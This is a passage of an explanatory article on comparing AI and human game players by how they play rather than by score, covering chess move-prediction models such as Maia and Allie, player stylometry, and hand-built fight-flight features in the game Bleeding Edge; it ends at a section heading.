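# Comparing AI and Human Players by How They Play, Not Only by Their Scores

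## What a score measures and what it leaves out

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence (AI) on games since the early chess and checkers programs. They usually report a program's performance as a score, such as points earned or games won, and compare it with people's scores. But players with very different habits can earn the same average score, so a smaller body of research compares how people and programs play. Researchers measure, for instance, how often a player attacks, how long a player stays with a familiar option, or whether a player keeps a promise, to see whether people and programs differ even when their results are similar. The studies cover chess, the Xbox combat game Bleeding Edge, small gambling tasks, and games in which large language models negotiate.

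A *score* is the number that a game or an experimenter assigns to a player's results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, the usual word is *reward*, and the number arrives step by step. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) sets out the usual bookkeeping. The rewards from T successive steps add up to a return, and the value of a way of playing is its expected return:

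V(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

V(π) is the total reward a player following π would earn per game, averaged over many games. Here π is a *policy*, the explicit or learned rule a player uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy can involve chance, so *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) defines it as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state of the game. The same paper ranks policies only by their average reward.

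A *behavioural feature* is a measured quantity that describes how someone plays and has a plain meaning, such as the share of encounters in which a player attacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see their partners' cards but not their own and can help each other only through restricted hints. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compares recorded human games of Hanabi with games by programs that imitate people. One of the features it uses is "communicativeness", or how often a player chooses to communicate information.

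Two tendencies come up repeatedly in this research, and *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) uses both. *Fight-flight* is a player's tendency to attack or move away when an enemy is near. *Explore-exploit* is a player's tendency to try uncertain options or take the best option already known. Which end of each scale is better depends on the game.

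The score is still a good place to start because the game computes it automatically and it puts people and neural networks on one scale. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) compares thirteen ways of describing a policy. It rates returns as easy to compute and usable in any environment with any set of actions, but low in expressiveness. A score is also hard to dispute, whereas researchers counting "attacks" must decide how near an enemy has to be before an attack is possible, and they may decide differently.

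A score still depends on the scoring rule. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) describes two ways to score Hanabi, in which a third failed play ends the game. Partial scoring counts the cards successfully played, up to 25. Strict scoring gives zero if the game ends on a third failure. A team that has successfully played 18 cards when it makes its third mistake scores 18 under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring.

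### Equal scores from different play

Suppose that in every round of a simple game a player meets an enemy. The player can leave and collect 10 safe points, or fight and get 20 points or nothing with equal chance. Player A always takes the safe points. Player B always fights. A averages 10 and so does B, since ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10, yet A's fight rate is 0 and B's is 1. Players in between do no better or worse. Someone who fights with probability q can expect

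(1 − q) × 10 + q × 10 = 10

whatever q is. In this game an average of 10 carries no information at all about how often a player fights.

The spread of scores distinguishes A from B even though their averages match. A earns 10 every round, while B earns either 0 or 20, with a standard deviation of 10. A published average hides most of this difference, because over 100 rounds the standard deviation of B's average is only 1 point. But suppose player C never fights and always opens a locked chest that holds 20 points half the time and is otherwise empty. C's scores follow exactly the same distribution as B's, so no statistic that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

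The payoffs in this example were chosen to match, but ties also arise without that. A game of 20 two-way choices, with no chance and no opponent, allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 lines of play. If the final score is a whole number from 0 to 25, at least one score must be shared by more than 40,000 of those lines. Ties can occur among the best players too. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, treat it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, which typically visit different states or take different actions. In some games, a top score does narrow down how the player played. For example, if there is only one winning line, every winner plays it. How much a score leaves open therefore depends on the game and the level of play.

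The same problem exists outside games. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that image classifiers can reach the same average accuracy while failing on different images. It uses Cohen's κ to measure how often two systems are right or wrong together, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. Two classifiers that each get 80 images out of 100 right would agree on about 68 if their errors were independent (64 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong). If they fail on the same 20 images, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If they have no failures in common, they agree on only 60, and κ is (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that accuracy constrains only the mean, and that whether a model finds hard what people find hard can vary independently of it.

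Comparing behaviour requires a description beyond the score, and the choice of description matters. Kanervisto and colleagues define a behaviour characterisation in general terms as a function b that maps each policy to a point in a space of behaviours, together with a distance d that is never negative and is the same in both directions. Ideally, d is larger the more two policies differ in behaviour.

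Kanervisto and colleagues show that it can be misleading to use the actions a policy would choose in a fixed set of situations as b. Two policies may agree almost everywhere but differ in front of a doorway, so that only one of them enters the other half of the world. A comparison of their actions rates them as nearly identical. If two policies differ only in places that neither can reach, the same comparison may rate them as far apart although they behave identically. Kanervisto and colleagues prefer to compare the states that policies visit, which they summarise in long vectors of statistical parameters. These vectors separate policies well, but a person can't tell from them that one player is more aggressive than another. Behavioural features are less general but easier to understand.

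The game also has to leave players room to differ. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) point out in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* that Tic-Tac-Toe has so few legal moves that an observer has little evidence to judge players by. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which compares how people and language agents change with practice, used only games that people could play repeatedly, with actions a researcher could interpret and measures beyond final score or win rate. It excluded chess and Go because both take long study.

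### Two groups with the same averages

Two groups, like two individuals, can have the same averages but play differently. Suppose two groups play the fighting game above, and everyone plays the same number of rounds. In group X, half the players always fight and half never do. In group Y, every player fights half the time, as if by tossing a coin. Both groups have a mean score of 10 and a mean fight rate of 0.5.

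Suppose a researcher pools the rounds into one log per group. In both logs, half the entries are fights. The distribution of scores is also the same, with half the rounds ending with 10 points, a quarter with 20 and a quarter with 0. The researcher could not tell from the pooled data that group X contains two kinds of player and group Y only one.

The difference appears once the researcher computes the fight rate for each player separately, which makes it a *per-player feature*. In X the rates are 0 and 1. In Y they are all 0.5. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, puts a number on this:

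- Group X: ½ × (0 − 0.5)² + ½ × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25
- Group Y: (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0

*Between-player variation* is how much a feature differs from one player to the next, as opposed to how much one player varies from game to game. If the researcher codes each fight in the pooled logs as 1 and each retreat as 0, the variance is 0.25 in both groups. All of it lies between players in X, where each player always makes the same choice, and within players in Y, where each player fights half the time.

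A second measure, the *earth mover's distance*, compares whole distributions. It treats each group's fight rates as earth piled along a line from 0 to 1, and finds the least movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Movement is the share of players moved times the distance they move. In group X, half the players have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 1, while everyone in group Y has a rate of 0.5. To turn X into Y, both halves must move by 0.5, so the distance is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. That is large for a rate that can only run from 0 to 1, even though the two groups have the same mean.

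The earth mover's distance does not distinguish a shift in the whole group from a change in how much its members vary. A third group in which everybody always fights would also be 0.5 away from Y, but in that case the whole group has shifted and its members are still all alike. A reader therefore needs the means and variances too.

The variances of 0.25 and 0 describe the players' underlying fight rates, which nobody observes directly. A researcher sees a limited number of encounters, and luck spreads out the observed rates. After one encounter each, every member of Y has an observed rate of either 0 or 1, so Y looks just like X. After ten encounters each, luck alone still gives Y's observed rates a variance of 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, or a standard deviation of about 0.16. Any comparison of how varied two groups are therefore depends on how many encounters each player's rate is based on, and on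 whether that number is similar in both groups.

### Average, spread and process

Studies that look past the score may compare AI and human players on their average behaviour, the spread of behaviour across players, or the process behind their choices. A finding about one of these is easily mistaken for a finding about another. Groups X and Y show that we can't tell from similar averages whether the spread is also similar.

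*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models play standard games from behavioural economics. It reports two main findings: the models reproduce human patterns of response in aggregate, and they become more deterministic as their capability increases. Both can be true because a model's choices can stay close to the human average while varying very little. Matching that average therefore does not mean that a model plays as people do.

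Some measures of human likeness reward a lack of variety. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that, on average across games, a random answer from a language model was more probable under the distribution of human answers than a random human answer was. A player with no variety at all could achieve the same result. If 60% of people choose option 1 and 40% choose option 2, a program that always chooses option 1 gives an answer with a probability of 0.6 under the human distribution. A randomly chosen person's answer has an average probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

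People vary a great deal in how they play. Świechowski and Ślęzak say that players differ by age, experience and taste, and often do things with no bearing on the goal, such as stopping to admire the scenery or, with a character who leaves a trail of ice, running around to draw shapes on the ground. "Playing like a human" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean resembling the typical person or resembling the range of people. Sharma and colleagues focus on the range, and report that their human players varied in how readily they fought, while their AI players seemed much alike.

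Process is harder to measure. Suppose two players each attack in half of their encounters, one by tossing a coin and the other by attacking only weak enemies, which make up half the enemies in the game. Their fight rates are the same, and a group of players like the first would have the same average and spread as a group like the second. The fight rate against weak enemies alone distinguishes the two players, since it is 0.5 for the coin-tosser and 1 for the other. Researchers can often keep refining features in this way, turning a question about process into one about more specific behaviour.

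Comparing behaviour cannot always reveal differences in how players make decisions, as Gross and colleagues demonstrate. They computed an optimal policy for a task and trained several neural networks to copy its choices, each from a different random starting point. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically in the task. Some of these networks still relied on different inputs. One might give most weight to the remaining fuel, for example, and another to its position on the map. These differences had practical effects when the environment changed, as groups of such networks that decided together were more robust than single ones. Matching behaviour is therefore evidence of how players make decisions only under the conditions in which it was observed.

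### Who needs to know

People who play a game with an AI agent respond to more than the result. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 29 people played Hanabi with SmartBot, an AI partner that followed hand-written rules, and with Other-Play, one that had learned by reinforcement learning. The team scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. With so few participants, the experiment may have missed a real difference in score, so the safest conclusion is that no detected difference explained the preference.

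*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, asked 241 people to rate their AI partners in the same game. The team's score correlated with the rating at 0.35, or 0.20 without a bot that moved at random. A measure of coordination computed from games between AI agents alone correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.52, or 0.33 without the random bot. None of these correlations is strong, and they rest on only eight agents. This time some of the agents trained by reinforcement learning were among the best liked, so the earlier preference for hand-written rules was not general.

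A program that can beat anybody may still be a poor substitute for a human opponent. *CogniPlay* (2025) notes that systems which surpass people at chess, Go or Dota 2 are still far from human-like. It suggests that human-like agents could replace players who lose their connection and make computer-controlled characters more realistic. Operators of games that ban bots instead want to know which behavior distinguishes a program from a person.

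For researchers who use AI agents in place of human subjects, the spread of decisions matters as much as the average. An experimenter who wants to know how many people would refuse an unfair offer learns little from agents that all respond like the typical person. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that social scientists have begun running experiments on language models, often because they cost less than human volunteers in a laboratory. The paper splits human decisions into what a classically rational player would do plus a correction, and argues that language models can reliably replace people only where the correction is small. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that language-model agents drifted towards rational, profit-maximising choices. Rewording the task and adding examples of human play made the agents more human-like, but none of the methods tested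 restored the full variety of human decisions. The paper recommends that researchers who use such agents publish an audit of the agents' behaviour alongside their results.

Some people must also predict what a system will do when circumstances change. Suppose players A and B now lose 50 points for each lost fight instead of none. Someone who knew only their past scores would have no reason to expect their results to differ, but someone who knew how often each one fights would. If neither changes policy, A will still collect 10 points a round, while B will lose 15 on average.

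## Chess players of equal rating who choose different moves

Chess puts people and programs on one scale of strength. A *rating* summarises a player's past results, and under the Elo system the gap between two ratings gives the score to expect from a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

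When the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, and since 10⁰ = 1, E_A = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A program and a person with equal ratings should therefore each score about half the points over many games. An advantage of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76. The formula does not take the players' moves into account, and an expected score of 0.5 is consistent with either all draws or each side winning half the games.

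The main studies of how people choose moves use games from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play and calculates it with Glicko-2, a system derived from Elo. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so a 1500 rating on Lichess may not mean the same strength as 1500 elsewhere.

### Weakened engines and Maia

The strongest chess programs, called *engines*, beat every human player, so websites weaken them to give people a fair game. They usually do this by limiting how many *plies* ahead the engine searches, where one ply is one move by one side. In the simplest version, an engine limited to three plies checks every legal sequence of three moves and ignores whatever comes later. It never overlooks a piece it can safely capture at once, but it misses traps that close on the fifth ply. A club player considers only a few moves and sometimes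 leaves a piece where the opponent can take it for free, but may follow a forced series of captures for many plies. The engine and the club player can lose equally often through different mistakes.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether weakened engines choose the same moves as weaker human players. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They dropped the first ten plies, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions per band remained. *Move-matching accuracy* is the share of these positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person played.

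The researchers limited the engine Stockfish to depths from 1 to 15 plies, and these versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Even the versions with the shallowest search matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%. For weaker versions of Leela, the researchers used copies from earlier in its training. Each copy matched players rated 1100 about as well as players rated 1900.

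McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which has a neural network like Leela's but learns to predict the move a person will play instead of the move most likely to win. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million human games from a different rating band. Maia correctly predicted between 46% and 53% of moves, and each version did best on players rated close to its own band. Its lowest accuracy, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of players rated 1100, equalled the best result of any engine.

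The study did not pair engines with people of the same rating, and Leela's internal ratings are not comparable with those on Lichess. But all the Stockfish versions matched human moves at similarly low rates. Even if one of them plays at the strength of a person rated 1500, it chose that person's move at most 41% of the time, while Maia did so more than half the time.

### What a match rate measures

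Players of equal rating don't always choose the same move in the same position. So a program that always plays the most popular move can match people more often than they match one another, as with the language models' answers above.

So 41% alone is not a sign of inhuman play. The gap between Stockfish and Maia on the same positions is better evidence, because Maia's higher accuracy means that human choices follow regular patterns that the engine's choices miss.

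*Perplexity* takes account of a program's whole range of predictions. If a program gives probability pᵢ to the move that a person played in position i, its perplexity over N positions is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine separate versions of Maia with one network that receives both players' ratings. Perplexity fell from 4.67 for the best earlier version to 4.07. A perplexity of 4 means the program was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four moves.

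Tang and colleagues also checked whether the predicted probability of the correct move rose with each step in rating, as it should since people usually improve gradually. It did in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and in about 1% for the original Maia, whose nine versions were trained separately.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, took a different approach with a program called Allie, which reads a chess game as a language model reads a sentence, with moves in place of words. The most accurate of these programs is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from fast games:

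| Program | Searches ahead | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | No | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | No | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6% |

Maia-2 learned from slower games, which may have lowered its accuracy here. Tang and colleagues note that the highest possible accuracy is far below 100%, because even the same person does not always choose the same move in the same position.

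### Similar moves, different strength

Two players can have equal ratings without choosing similar moves, or the reverse. When Tang and colleagues changed only the rating that Maia-2 received for the player to move, its predicted move changed in at most 22% of positions. By this estimate, players hundreds of points apart would usually be expected to make the same move, and their difference in strength comes from a minority of decisions.

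Zhang and colleagues saw this in live play when 2,412 people on Lichess played 7,483 games against four configurations of Allie and the original Maia. The two versions of Allie in the table differ by only 0.2 percentage points in move-matching. But against opponents rated 2500, the version without search performed like a player rated 2136, and the version with search like one rated 2528. The Elo formula gives an expected score of 11% for a deficit of 364 points, and the version without search scored 11.1% against opponents rated above 2400. A few serious mistakes per game barely affect average accuracy but can decide most games.

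Allie with search stayed close to its opponents' strength across the whole range. Its average gap was 49 points, compared with 146 for the original Maia.

### Features a person can read

A match rate shows how often an engine and a person choose the same move, but not how their choices differ. An engine that chooses a different move from a person in 59% of positions might attack too often or too rarely, or might trade pieces that people prefer to keep. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) similarly notes that Maia predicts human moves without explicitly modelling the thinking behind them. Some quantities in this research are easy to interpret, though, and could serve as behavioural features.

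Players of equal rating can differ in how their errors depend on the difficulty of the position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. If the best move is far better than the next best, there is only one good move, and it is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. They called a move a *blunder* if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A researcher could use these definitions to measure how often each player misses the only good move, and how often each blunders when several moves are good.

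McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg examined where the programs failed to predict human moves. Every program matched human moves better when one move stood out. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in easy and hard positions, and it persisted when the person blundered, so human mistakes are partly predictable. These results do not measure how often a person and an engine of equal strength blunder in the same kinds of position.

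Thinking time is easier to interpret because Lichess records it for every move. Allie predicts both a person's move and how many seconds they will spend on it. Its time predictions had a correlation of 0.697 with the real times, so they accounted for about half the variation (0.697² = 0.49). They tended to be too short, perhaps because people play most moves in fast games within five seconds. Allie also uses these predictions in its search, examining more continuations where it predicts that a person would think for longer. Some opponents complained that Allie paused over positions with only one reasonable move, but they knew they were playing a program, which could have affected their impressions.

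Allie can also resign, and does so when it rates resignation as more likely than any legal move and its own position as nearly lost. In recorded games, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player had not. In games of 80 positions, the 0.1% rate would lead to a premature resignation in at most about one game in twelve.

The time left on the clock affects which moves players choose. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) trained a network to predict human moves from the current position, the last 20 moves and the fraction of time remaining. Adding the previous moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a version given only the position, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.38. The full model reached 55.23% on its own test set, so the position-only version must have scored about 47.6%. Maia-2 scored well above that on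 other test sets from the board alone, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

Tang and colleagues left out earlier positions because they judged that these had little effect on human choices, but Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding the seven previous positions and no significant gain from adding more. People's choices evidently depend on more than the pieces on the board, so a fair comparison of two players of equal rating should give them the same recent moves and the same time on the clock. Most of these studies exclude moves made with less than 30 seconds left, so they don't show whether programs behave like people in a time scramble.

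### Recognising individual players

Players of equal rating also differ in the moves they choose. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) further trained copies of the original Maia, each on one person's games. The resulting models predicted their own players' moves more accurately than Maia did, by more than 4 percentage points. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the researchers correctly identified the player 98% of the time by finding the model that best predicted the moves. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone.

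This method needs thousands of games per player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces that number by first finding which of a fixed set of prototype players a new player resembles, then adjusting the model to the new player's own moves.

Identifying people from their decisions is called *behavioural stylometry*, after the study of authors' writing styles. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network for this task on games by 16,181 people. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training makes lists from the same player's games more alike and lists from different players' games less alike. The average of a player's lists is their profile, and the program assigns an anonymous set of games to the candidate with the closest profile.

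In the main test, the program had to identify 578 players from 100 anonymous games each, choosing among 2,844 possible identities. None of these players' games had been used in training. With whole games the program was right 98% of the time, but a simple comparison of opening moves was right 93% of the time. Many players learn a few openings and repeat them, so their opening moves reflect memory more than how they decide. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the program was still right 86% of the time, while a simple comparison of the next few moves was right only about 24% of the time.

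Differences in strength do not explain this result. When the researchers used only players with ratings close to 1900, the program still correctly identified them by their moves 92.6% of the time. The rise from 86% may mean little, because a narrower rating band probably contains fewer candidates, which would make the task easier.

It is less certain how stable such a style is. The researchers divided each player's games at random between the known and anonymous sets, so both sets could come from the same months. The test therefore shows that a player's games resemble one another, but not that the player's style lasts for years. Style also depends on the opening. When the researchers split one person's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two profiles were on average as far apart as those of different people. Players were still grouped by their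 favourite first move when the profiles used only move 15 onwards. The program may recognise players partly by the kinds of position their openings lead to, and not only by how they handle those positions.

The earlier individual models show how much the opening can matter. Their 98% accuracy in identifying players came from whole games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had reported similar results from the later parts of games, but when they tested the same method from move 15 onward in the stylometry study, it identified only 55% of the 400 players, while the newer program identified 95%. The newer program did much worse with top players, correctly naming 31% of them from 2,157 candidates, though it had trained only on amateurs.

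The 512 numbers are *learned codes* and, like the vectors of Kanervisto and colleagues, have no plain meaning. Some codes are easier to interpret. Monroe and colleagues found that many of Maia-3's internal features respond to familiar chess patterns, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. These features show what the network has learned about positions. They would describe individual players only if somebody counted, say, how often each player allows a fork.

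### How far ahead people look

Searching ahead may be one process that separates people from engines, and how much it helps predict human moves depends on the player's strength. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Allie's search improved its predictions only for players rated about 2300 and above.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, studied even stronger players. His program takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, evaluates them with Stockfish, and adjusts those probabilities. This improved predictions by less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, and by about 22% for players rated above 3000, measured by the average log-probability of the move played. Carlson compared versions with and without Stockfish's evaluations, trained on the same data, and attributes the gain above 2800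 to the evaluations. The gain was especially large in positions where Maia-3's most probable move failed tactically and the player had avoided it.

Carlson takes this as evidence that elite players calculate. But they may also recognise the danger from experience, in which case Stockfish's evaluations would improve the predictions just as well. Carlson himself cites an older finding by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot that masters calculate little more than weaker players. Cheating is another possible explanation, since a person secretly using an engine would also avoid tactical mistakes. Engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the data from players rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them. The remaining data came from only 105 people. Club-level games were almost free of the problem.

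Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied how people reason about games they have never played. They created 121 two-player board games, most of them unfamiliar variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and winning rules. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the first player's expected payoff.

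They compared the answers with a model that plays each game against itself a few times in simulation. At each turn it looks only one move ahead, and gives each possible move a a value V(a) for how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then chooses at random, favouring better moves:

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / Σ exp(V(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves b, and a smaller τ makes the best move more likely. The researchers call this simulation "fast" because it runs few games and "flat" because it barely searches. It explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average estimates, about as much as any model could, given the noise in their answers. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65%, and random play explained 47%. The deeper model also valued positions in a more sophisticated way, but increasing the depth alone still made the fit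 worse.

This experiment tested only the judgements people made before they played. Collins and colleagues report that the same model also generally captures how beginners choose moves, but they do not claim this about experienced chess players, who have had years to learn which lines are worth following.

The fewer games each person simulates, the more their estimates should differ. Suppose a win for the first player counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two are equally likely. Estimates based on one simulated game each would have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1/√6, or about 0.41, for six games each and 0.1 for a hundred. Collins and colleagues compared the spread of the model's estimates with the spread of people's, using the earth mover's distance among other measures, and found the best fit at five to seven simulated games per person.

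## Bleeding Edge: turning game logs into features of each player

Players' actions are harder to compare in a combat game than in chess, where everyone in the same position chooses from the same short list of moves. In Ninja Theory's Bleeding Edge, a player uses two joysticks and twelve buttons, and two people can chase the same enemy without ever pressing the same buttons at the same time. A researcher must therefore first decide which stretches of play count as the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Research made these decisions by hand, and used the results to compare people with an AI agent that had learned to predict people's actions from recordings of their play.

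Two teams of four fight each other in every game. The study covers the Power Collection mode, which has two phases. In the collection phase, teams gather power cells from clusters around the map, and can stay near their base or risk going further. In the deposit phase, they score by carrying the cells to certain platforms while the other team tries to stop them. Players choose from 13 characters of three types. Damage characters are good at killing enemies, tanks absorb a lot of damage, and supports heal teammates.

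The researchers chose this game because they had access to its data, and they used logs of about 100,000 games. Individual comparisons use much smaller subsets. The main fight-flight analysis of human players covers 637 games by 123 people, who each played at least three games as Daemon, a damage character.

Researchers had already built readable features by hand. *Utility of a Behavlets approach to a Decision theoretic predictive player model* (Cowley and Charles, 2016) studied Pac-Man players with *Behavlets*, features that describe whole sequences of actions. *How to advance general game playing artificial intelligence by player modelling* (Cowley, 2016) ties them to traits such as aggression and caution. One Behavlet records whether a player keeps hunting ghosts after the power pill has worn off, and another whether they wait beside a pill to lure ghosts closer. In 105 games by 37 people,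 a program using Behavlets predicted 70.5% of moves, compared with 39% for a program that scored single moments of the game and 36% for random guessing. About half the gain over guessing came from one feature, Points_Max, which affects every prediction.

### Opportunities and responses

Sharma and colleagues build their features from *task-sets*, a term from psychology. A task-set describes a behaviour and has two conditions. The *affordance* is met when the situation allows the behaviour, and the *completion* is met when the player then does it. In one of their examples, a policy for fetching a snack would specify every step from the living room to the kitchen, but the task-set "when hungry, go to the kitchen for a snack" applies to people in any building.

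Affordances also account for differences in opportunity. Suppose that enemies come near one player 100 times in a game and the player attacks 30 times, while enemies come near another player 40 times and that player attacks 20 times. The second player attacked at 50% of opportunities and the first at 30%, although the first would seem more aggressive from the number of attacks alone.

Four pairs of task-sets measure fight-flight. One of them concerns a weakened enemy:

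- **Affordance:** the nearest enemy is within 2,100 distance units and has less than half its health left.
- **Completion of fight:** the player deals damage.
- **Completion of flight:** the player moves away from the nearest enemy while that enemy is within 3,500 units.

The other three pairs use the same completions and limit of 2,100 units, but different affordances. In one, the enemy has more than half its health and the player is moving towards it. In the other two, the player has just taken damage, and the enemy has a larger share of its health left than the player in one pair and a smaller share in the other. Separate pairs can distinguish a player who attacks only weak enemies from one who attacks enemies regardless of their health.

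The conditions describe movements and damage, not intentions, so a player who turns away from an enemy to pick up a power cell completes the flight task-set. A player who shoots while backing away can complete fight and flight at the same time.

Explore-exploit has three pairs of task-sets. The first applies when the player can see one or more clusters of power cells, all more than 2,100 units away. Moving towards the nearest cluster completes the exploit task-set, and moving away from it completes the explore task-set. The other two pairs apply when the player is carrying cells and moves towards or away from the nearest platform, with one pair for active platforms and one for inactive ones.

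These conditions only loosely capture a willingness to try uncertain options. A player who ignores the nearest cluster and heads for a bigger one in plain sight also counts as exploring, as does a player who runs from an enemy in the wrong direction.

The affordance for solo and group play occurs when no teammate is within 3,500 units of the player. The player completes the solo task-set if the nearest teammate is more than 2,100 units away, and the regrouping task-set if a teammate is closer than that. Two more task-sets distinguish joining exactly one teammate from joining several. The player already meets the solo condition when the affordance occurs, but to regroup, the player and a teammate must move at least 1,400 units closer together.

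There is some evidence that the task-sets capture real differences in what characters do. The researchers counted how often different task-sets coincided for each type of character. Support characters overlapped most with task-sets that involve healing, and damage characters with those that involve dealing damage, as the game's designers presumably intended. This doesn't test whether "flight" or "explore" is the right name for a movement.

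### From opportunities to curves

The game log records the state of play at successive *timesteps*. For each pair, the researchers find every timestep t at which both behaviours were possible. They then calculate how often the player completed each behaviour x timesteps later:

P(completion at t + x | both possible at t) = (completions x timesteps after both were possible) / (timesteps at which both were possible)

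Plotting this probability against x gives one curve for fight and one for flight. After each opportunity, the researchers count completions only until the next opportunity arises.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that fight and flight were both possible at 100 timesteps, and that a player completed them this many times:

| Timesteps later | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
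| Dealt damage | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Moved away | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 48 |

Dividing each count by 100 gives the heights of the curves. The fight curve peaks at 0.06 after two timesteps, and the flight curve peaks at 0.15 after four. If the area under a curve is the sum of its heights, the areas are 0.12 for fight and 0.48 for flight, and the ratio of fight to flight is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

A second invented player has areas of 0.24 and 0.40, which give a ratio of 0.60. Both players mostly flee, but the second is relatively more inclined to fight.

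A ratio below 1 means "mostly flee" only in the sense that the player spent more timesteps moving away than dealing damage. Both areas are divided by the same number of opportunities, so that number cancels out of the ratio. For the first player, this leaves 12 timesteps of dealing damage against 48 of moving away. Those 48 timesteps could follow 48 different opportunities or as few as 15, since a long retreat is counted at every timestep. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the player fled from most enemies.

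A retreat also lasts longer than a blow, which lowers the ratio even for bold players. Sharma and colleagues describe all their human players as inclined to flee on an absolute scale, but the definitions may account for part of this. Comparing one player with another is safer because the same definitions apply to both.

Even then, the flight area depends on speed. A player who starts 2,100 units from an enemy and gains 140 units per timestep takes ten timesteps to get 3,500 units away, and adds up to ten completions to the count. A player who gains 280 units per timestep takes five timesteps and adds at most five completions. The faster player can look less inclined to flee only because they escaped sooner. Comparing people who play the same character reduces this problem if characters differ in speed, but it does not control for how hard the enemy chases.

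### Thirty-six features per player

Each curve provides three features: its area, its maximum, and the time at which it reaches the maximum. Dividing each fight feature by the matching flight feature gives three more. For the first invented player, the full set is:

| | Area | Maximum | Time of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Flight | 0.48 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Fight ÷ flight | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

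Each pair of task-sets therefore gives 9 features, and the four fight-flight pairs give 4 × 9 = 36. The three explore-exploit pairs would give 3 × 9 = 27. The researchers average each player's data over all of that player's games, so each player has one value for each feature.

Of the 36 features, 24 come directly from the curves and the other 12 are ratios of those 24. The ratios add no new information, but they are easier to interpret. A low area ratio means a player spends far more time moving away than dealing damage, and a low time ratio means the player's attacks tend to come sooner after an opportunity than their retreats do.

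A handful of completions can change the time of a curve's maximum, but they affect its area less because the area uses every completion. In the invented example, six more completions at the first timestep would move the peak of the flight curve from four timesteps to one, while its area would rise only from 0.48 to 0.54. The 123 Daemon players averaged about five games each, so part of the variation between them may be luck.

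### How UMAP draws a map of players

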